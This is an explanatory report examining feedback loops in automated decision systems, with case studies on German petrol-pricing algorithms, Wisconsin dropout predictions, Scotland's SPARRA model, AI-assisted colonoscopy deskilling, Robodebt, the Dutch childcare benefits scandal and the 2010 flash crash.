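Other changes could look like adoption. If a local price war ended, for example, a station might change its prices less often, respond to rivals differently and earn a higher margin, all without new software. Using the head office's decision reduces this problem, because a local price war wouldn't change how the brand's other stations behave. But a head office could have told its stations to aim for higher margins when it offered them software. That would probably also have raised margins at stations without competitors, where the study found no increase.

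It is harder to tell how the software weakened competition. After every station in a market had adopted it, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to the punishments that hold a cartel together. The study used quick reactions to rivals as one sign of adoption, which partly accounts for the faster response, so the difference between cuts and rises is more informative.

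The stations may also have had the same supplier, since many German stations adopted software from a2i Systems (Harrington, 2024, *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*). A firm that writes its own pricing program wants to maximise its own profit, but an outside supplier knows that its program will compete against itself when rivals buy it. Harrington wrote in January 2024 that nobody had documented learning programs raising prices by themselves in a real market, even though the article cites the petrol study as evidence of harm to competition.

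Harrington proposes a test for whether competitors coordinated their decisions to buy from one supplier. In Harrington's model, the average price that adopters charge rises with the number of adopters if they coordinated, and stays the same if they decided independently. The German margins resemble the coordinated case. But programs that had learned to collude without an agreement could produce the same pattern, and the data don't identify which stations shared a supplier. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved, and they want competition authorities to carry out a census of the software.

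The distinction matters legally because agreeing to fix prices is generally unlawful, whereas separately adopting software that learns to avoid price cuts breaks no competition law in most countries. ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* describes a 2026 lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that Californian petrol stations delegated pricing to a common algorithm that gave them access to confidential information.

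The German result may not carry over to other markets. Bichler and colleagues say the size of the threat elsewhere is disputed, partly because most simulations use Q-learning and there is little evidence that firms do. Harrington cites a study of American apartment rents by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, which found that landlords with pricing software raised rents faster in booms and cut them more in busts. Where more landlords used the software, rents could also rise at buildings without it. A researcher who only compared buildings with and without the software within one city would miss this spillover.

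### A dropout warning that predicted well

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department introduced the Dropout Early Warning System to help schools identify pupils who needed support. It used more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools, including test scores and family income, to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The department recommended, but did not require, that schools attend to the high-risk group first.

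Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade, at about age 14. About 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. The scores had an AUC of 0.80.

An earlier evaluation had estimated the AUC at 0.86. As in the heart-attack example, the fall could mean that the warnings were helping, but the earlier estimate may also have been too optimistic.

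The labels came from cut-offs, so the researchers could compare nearly identical pupils. Pupils were labelled high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5 percent, and moderate-risk if it was between that and about 81.5 percent. The researchers compared pupils within 1 percentage point of a cut-off, in districts that had looked at the scores at least once a year.

| Change of label | Pupils compared | Effect on graduating on time | 95% range |
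|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

These results are too imprecise to show whether the labels worked. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The state labels roughly 7,000 pupils in each grade as high-risk. If the effect at the cut-off applied to all of them, the estimate would mean about 340 more graduates a year, with a range from about 140 fewer to 830 more. With twice as many pupils near the cut-off, the range around an estimate of the same size would just have excluded zero.

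The comparison could also miss a real benefit. If counsellors ignored the labels and used the scores to help everyone below 85 percent, pupils on both sides of each cut-off would get the same help. Their graduation rates would then not jump at the cut-off, even if the help worked well. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also tested whether adding the scores to the other facts about pupils improved predictions of who graduated. It might have done so if the scores had changed pupils' outcomes, but this test was inconclusive too.

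A randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 other Midwestern schools, with about 38,000 pupils, was only slightly more encouraging. After a year, fewer pupils were chronically absent in the schools with a system, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

One possible explanation is that schools lacked the money or guidance to help the pupils who were flagged. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did in response. As a result, nobody can tell whether flagged pupils got no help or got help that didn't work.

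The scores could also have sent help to the wrong pupils. Among pupils who graduated at a rate of 80 percent, White pupils had scores of around 35 percent and other pupils around 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached these White pupils before others who were equally likely to graduate.

#### Whether the individual scores were needed

Perdomo and colleagues then built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, so all pupils in the same school environment got the same score. Of the 11 percent of pupils with the highest predicted risk, 68 percent graduated. A model that also used facts about individual pupils identified a group in which 61 percent graduated. The researchers argue that help which raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in one group as in the other, since few pupils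 in either were certain to graduate.

Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working with whole schools or districts is also easier to act on. Schools can't provide smaller classes or better buildings to one pupil at a time, and five schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. But the argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which the study could not test precisely. A school-based approach would also overlook struggling pupils in successful schools, although the researchers expect those schools to have more staff time for them.

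### A Scottish model that learned from its predecessor's effects

Since 2006, Scotland's health service has used a model called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. Its third version, introduced in 2012 and 2013, gave nearly everyone in Scotland a new score each month for their risk of emergency admission over the next year. General practitioners (GPs) could look up their patients' scores and offer extra care to those at high risk.

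*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth version of the tool, built from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. GPs had access to the third version's scores throughout that period. If they acted on the scores and prevented admissions, the new model could underestimate some patients' risk, as with the readmission model retrained on patients it had helped.

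Suppose patients with a certain combination of illnesses have a 40 percent risk of hospital admission without extra care. The old model predicts 40 percent, their GPs arrange regular visits, and only 25 percent are admitted. The new model, trained on those records, predicts 25 percent. If it replaces the old one and GPs offer visits only when the predicted risk is above 30 percent, the visits stop and the risk returns to 40 percent.

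Liley and colleagues would ideally have GPs act on the old score, then look at the new score and act again. Since that is impractical, they propose showing GPs the higher of the two scores. In the example, GPs would still see 40 percent and the visits would continue. The combined score is slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the new score alone, so a developer comparing them by AUC would choose the new score alone, even though it is more dangerous.

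Keeping the old model would also have a drawback, because it is worse at identifying people at high risk. The new version raised the AUC only from 0.781 to 0.799, but the 50,000 people it ranked highest included about 4,000 more who had an emergency admission or died within a year than the old model's top 50,000 did.

Taking the higher score also preserves some of the old model's mistakes. If a new drug had reduced the risk to 25 percent for everyone with those illnesses, GPs would still see a score of 40 percent and might spend time on patients who no longer needed it. A fifth version would have the same problem, and taking the highest of three scores would make overestimates even more common.

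Nobody knows how large the effect in Scotland is, because the third version was so widely available that the researchers had no comparable patients whose GPs lacked access to it. They identified the problem by reasoning about how the data arose, and chose a remedy that doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

They also warn that fewer admissions don't always mean healthier patients. Long-term steroid tablets would keep some people with mild asthma out of hospital, but can do more harm than the admissions they prevent. A health service that judged SPARRA only by emergency admissions would count this side effect as a success.

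### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can become cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations that find at least one. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and a review of 20 randomised trials found that it raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how the same doctors perform when the AI software is off. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months afterwards.

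| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

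If the software caused the decline in doctors' unaided detection, ordinary trials of such software may overstate its benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may also do worse than they would have if they had never used AI. In the later months, detection was 2.9 points higher with the software on than with it off. Detection with the software was still 3.1 points lower than in the earlier months, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

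This is a before-and-after comparison, however, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, close to when the centres adopted the software. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have examined each patient less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they usually search for growths. All four centres adopted the software within three weeks, so their adoption dates were too close together to separate its effect from that of the suspension. Centres that never adopted it would have made a useful comparison.

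Detection also fell unevenly, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. Measured against each group's earlier rate, the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates at some centres may partly have returned to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

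Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, because they had got used to having the software as a backup. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using such software, which would fit either explanation. The remedy depends on which is right, since practice without AI might restore lost skill but not necessarily attention.

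Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in 2026 that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. The paper recommends randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without regular exposure to AI. The Polish result is a good reason to run such trials and to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance, but it is too weak by itself to justify switching the software off.

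### Records that make a loop visible

In all four cases, better records would have answered questions that the researchers had to leave open.

| System | Available records | Missing records |
|---|---|---|
| German petrol pricing | Every station's prices | Which stations used software, and whose |
| Wisconsin dropout warnings | Scores and graduations | What schools did for flagged pupils |
| Scottish admission scores | Scores, admissions and prescriptions | Most of what GPs did for patients at high risk |
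| Polish colonoscopy | Whether AI was on and what doctors found | How long doctors spent looking |

To detect a feedback loop, an institution needs to record the prediction, the action that followed and the outcome for each person. If a model gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk of admission and 25 are admitted, the model may have overestimated the risk, or GPs may have prevented 15 admissions. Suppose the records show that 60 of the patients received extra visits. If 9 of those 60 were admitted and 16 of the other 40 were, the prediction was right for patients without visits. If a quarter of each group was admitted, the model probably overestimated the risk and the visits probably did little.

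This comparison is still unreliable if GPs visited the patients they thought they could help most. The institution can get better evidence by moving its cut-off up or down slightly at random each month. Patients near the cut-off would then get or miss the extra visits by chance, and these are the patients whose need for help the institution is already least certain about. The institution would also need to record which cut-off and model version were in use.

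Recording whether anyone saw the prediction is useful too, since a prediction nobody sees can't change an outcome. In Wisconsin, login records showed that about two-thirds of districts regularly used the system, so the researchers could leave out the districts that didn't.

Records of the people a system scores still don't show harm to anyone else. The petrol study could compare whole markets because Germany publishes the prices of all stations, including those without software. But Clark and Ershov point out that this transparency also gives pricing programs data to learn from and lets them track rivals' prices perfectly. A policy meant to help drivers compare prices may therefore have made it easier for stations to avoid competing. Regulators could still study such a market if they collected the data privately or published it after a delay, although drivers would then lose access to live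 prices.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act directly addresses some feedback loops in *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes most credit scoring. If such a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for systems such as credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

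The wording suits a lender's model that updates itself every night. It fits SPARRA less well, because the formula in the third version stayed fixed for a decade while GPs acted on its scores. A similar model in the EU might not be covered by the duty because it doesn't learn after release, even though its replacement would be trained on records that the first model had helped to change.

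## What official inquiries found in government and markets

Official inquiries can obtain a record of what people inside an organisation knew and did, which the researchers in Wisconsin and Germany lacked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an Australian inquiry with legal power to demand evidence, received more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses before it reported in July 2023. Such evidence can show how an organisation responded to its own metric, including who had reason to keep quiet about problems.

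But inquiries study disasters, which makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose lawyers object to 30 new government programmes, all 30 go ahead, and 3 end in scandal. An inquiry into each scandal would find an ignored objection, although no scandal followed the other 27 objections. Hindsight also makes it easy to assume that officials saw what is now obvious. Documents written before the harm help because hindsight can't have changed their contents, though it can still affect which ones an inquiry stresses.

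Of the three cases below, only the Dutch tax authority's involved a model that learned from data. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a simple arithmetic rule, and the selling program in the 2010 flash crash followed fixed instructions. All three cases matter for AI because in each one an automated step could raise the number that people used to control or judge it, and a learning system can do the same.

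### Robodebt and the people who didn't reply

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year or the period their employer had given, and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the year's income gives A$500 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the person appears to owe 13 × A$250, or A$3,250. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to be misjudged, because the tax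 year and the academic year don't coincide.

Robodebt's metric was budget savings. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the Royal Commission's overview, as reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The forecast relied on 866,857 mismatches between tax and benefit records from three earlier years. But a mismatch isn't necessarily an overpayment, and staff had already checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files from each of those years, which had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

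In the manual checks, an officer contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Anyone who didn't reply, or whose explanation the department didn't accept, got a debt based on averaging, usually with a 10 percent penalty. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. By September 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it had once checked in a year.

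This created a perverse incentive, because a letter sent to an old address got no reply, and the missing reply produced a debt that counted towards the savings. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The department told the public that about 80 percent of its early letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, since many of the debts existed only because someone hadn't replied.

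The department's own tests also showed that averaging could suggest large savings while getting most debts wrong. In 2014 staff applied averaging to a set of old cases and found an overpayment in 94 percent of them, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The department's analysis that year also found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from those staff had worked out by hand.

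#### Where the warnings went

The table follows the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal that goes to Cabinet leaves out averaging and says that income assessment won't change |
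| Mid-2015 | About 60 percent of people in a pilot don't respond, far more than the budget assumed | A written brief for the head of Human Services goes no further |
| Early 2016 | A compliance officer reports that staff can't investigate discrepancies properly | The process continues, and a year later the department's head tells staff that nothing about it has changed |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is too little evidence for a debt | The department doesn't appeal and keeps averaging |
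| August 2018 | Outside solicitors say in a draft that the law doesn't permit averaging of this kind | Nobody has the draft put into final form |

The information existed, but it usually reached people who would have suffered for passing it on. The Royal Commission describes intense pressure for savings and a fear of delivering bad news. Once the government had put the savings in its budget, stopping the scheme would have left a shortfall. Instead, the government twice extended the scheme to further years.

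The tribunal could have acted as a balancing loop, because each successful appeal was evidence that the method was wrong. But the department corrected the individual case and kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers could rarely learn of them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 also ended up protecting the scheme. Social Services first gave the Ombudsman only a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When pressed for earlier advice, it produced the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why the two differed. The Ombudsman's April report accepted that the debts the system raised were accurate on the available information, and ministers then cited the report as independent proof that the scheme was sound.

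Robodebt eventually raised the department's own costs, because so many people needed help that it had to hire large numbers of temporary staff. The scheme never produced the promised savings. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies at A$971 million.

#### What the scheme cost people

In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had agreed in 2020 to refund the money and cancel the debts, and a first settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million in compensation. The new settlement provides up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation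 and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

About 116,000 people have registered. Most can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which may pay more but takes longer. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme stopped.

The settlement also covers some people who never received a letter but developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died and a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. Counts of debts raised or dollars recovered would not have included those losses.

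#### Two inquiries, one set of documents

The first settlement shows how much an inquiry's findings can depend on the power to demand documents. The judge who approved it in 2021 wasn't convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and said that "a stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). At the time, the claimants didn't have access to many of the documents that the Royal Commission later made public. Those documents became the basis for a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared, and the case was reopened.

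Inquiries can disagree about what people thought even when they have the documents. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a brief in February 2015 saying that the plan needed new legislation. A month later he took a proposal to Cabinet that said no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission concluded that, by failing to ask why the two documents differed, he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed in 2026, noting that the proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget, that ministers worked mainly from summaries, and that the departments had vouched for the proposal's contents. It blamed the departments for not telling him.

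The anti-corruption body examined six people and found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

It also accepted that two of the officials who developed the scheme honestly believed they were changing very little. Staff had long used averaging "as a last resort", when an officer had searched for better information and found none. The new system also used averaging as a last resort, but without an officer searching first. This is probably the part of Robodebt most relevant to AI, because an organisation can automate a rule that worked tolerably well and, without noticing, remove the human work it depended on.

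Machine learning could have made things worse. If the department had trained a model on its finished cases, people who never replied would have appeared in the data as owing money. The model would have learned to find more people like them, and it would have appeared accurate when tested on the same records.

A simulation built beforehand, like the one of the appeals backlog, might have predicted the surge in enquiries. But the department didn't need one to learn that the debts were wrong or that most people wouldn't reply, because it had measured both before the full launch. Routine administrative remedies are more useful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind promised savings, that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions, and that a public body audit automated decisions. The government had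 carried out the first of these recommendations by February 2026.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and the tax authority settles the difference later. They must also pay part of the cost themselves. After a fraud scandal in 2013, politicians demanded tougher checks, and the government expected the recovered money to cover the cost of the extra work.

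The automated step was a risk model that learned from past applications which new ones were likely to contain errors. Officials then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. However, a legal rule that people applied turned an error into a catastrophe. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year.

If childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents can document only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, they are €500 short but have to repay the full €10,000. An agency that measures its success by money recovered will therefore score very well by pursuing small mistakes by families with large benefits, who tend to have low incomes. Many parents ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and their children grew up with the consequences.

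A learning model that selects mostly foreign applicants for checks can create the same loop as the simulated police patrols, because officials find errors only in the applications they check. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully discriminated by using applicants' nationality in the risk model, and in 2021 fined it €2.75 million. The findings don't show how much of the harm came through the model. Many of the worst-affected families came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childminding agency and treated all its customers as likely fraudsters.

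As in Australia, people inside and outside the agency objected early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising that the agency had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Managers didn't act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also criticised the agency's handling of the same case in August 2017. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019, so officials could cite its rulings when parents complained.

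*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, again found failures in all three branches of the state.

Compensation has been slow. The government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each, and close to 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, far more than early estimates of about 26,000. Officials were still processing claims for further damage in 2025. The fixed sum was meant to help people quickly, but the queue grew because officials still had to decide whether each applicant was a victim.

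A model built beforehand could have shown part of this. The authority could have used its own records to compare error rates and scores across nationalities, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients, and a simple simulation would have shown how selective checking reinforces itself. No model was needed to see the effect of the all-or-nothing rule, because working through a single case would show that a €500 gap led to a €10,000 demand.

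### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and securities. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

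At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Volume is a reasonable guide when it reflects buyers who want to keep what they buy. That afternoon, many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They soon sold the contracts on, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared.

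A short calculation shows when such a loop becomes dangerous. Let b be the volume that would trade each minute without the program, and suppose traders pass on each contract it sells r times within a minute. Then

next minute's volume = b + 0.09 × (1 + r) × this minute's volume

If nobody passes contracts on, volume settles at about 1.1 times b. If traders pass each contract on five times, volume settles at about 2.2 times b, and the program sells about twice as fast. Above about ten times, 0.09 × (1 + r) exceeds 1, and volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or something else stops the growth. The condition for volume to settle has the same form as the one for repeated retraining, where each response must be smaller than the change that caused it.

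The program finished in about 20 minutes. In a similar sale earlier, the same company had used traders as well as programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

Every trader could see warning signs before the program started. A measure of expected volatility had risen by 22.5 percent that day, and the value of waiting offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55 percent. But whoever chose the program's settings had left price and time outside its system boundary, so it responded only to volume.

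Much of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with the sale. As prices dropped, many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares switched their systems off. There were then almost no buyers for small investors' automatic sell orders, and some shares traded for a penny. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 percent away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at half price could not have the trade cancelled under that rule.

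A five-second halt in E-Mini trading stopped the fall. Buyers returned, and prices rose even though the program kept selling for several more minutes.

#### The dispute over the cause

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time prices hit bottom and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery, which is one reason to doubt that it alone caused the crash. CME Group, which owns the exchange, soon objected that the sale was a small part of the day's trading.

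The staff's figures support a middle position. In the 13 minutes before the low, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts, and those buying contracts to keep bought about 50,000. Without the 35,000 contracts the program sold, sales would have been about 45,000, which buyers could have absorbed. This assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way, which is doubtful because many were reacting to the falling price.

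In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. They alleged that he had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to manipulation charges in 2016. The staff report hadn't mentioned him. How much his orders contributed remains disputed, since he had used similar tactics on many days when the market did not crash.

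Regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and the full report less than five months after it, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Working quickly let them introduce new trading pauses for individual shares within weeks, but investigators who work quickly can settle on a cause before they have all the evidence.

This is the only one of the three cases in which people could have learned something new from a model built beforehand. The loop through volume is easy to simulate, and a test with fast resellers would have shown the program speeding up as the market weakened. The fund company would still have had to guess how often other traders would resell its contracts, because it could have learned this only from those traders' records, which the regulators collected afterwards. A company that gives an AI agent a target such as a share of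 trading volume faces the same uncertainty, but it can at least run the agent against traders who resell everything they buy and check whether the agent's sales speed up when there are no new buyers.
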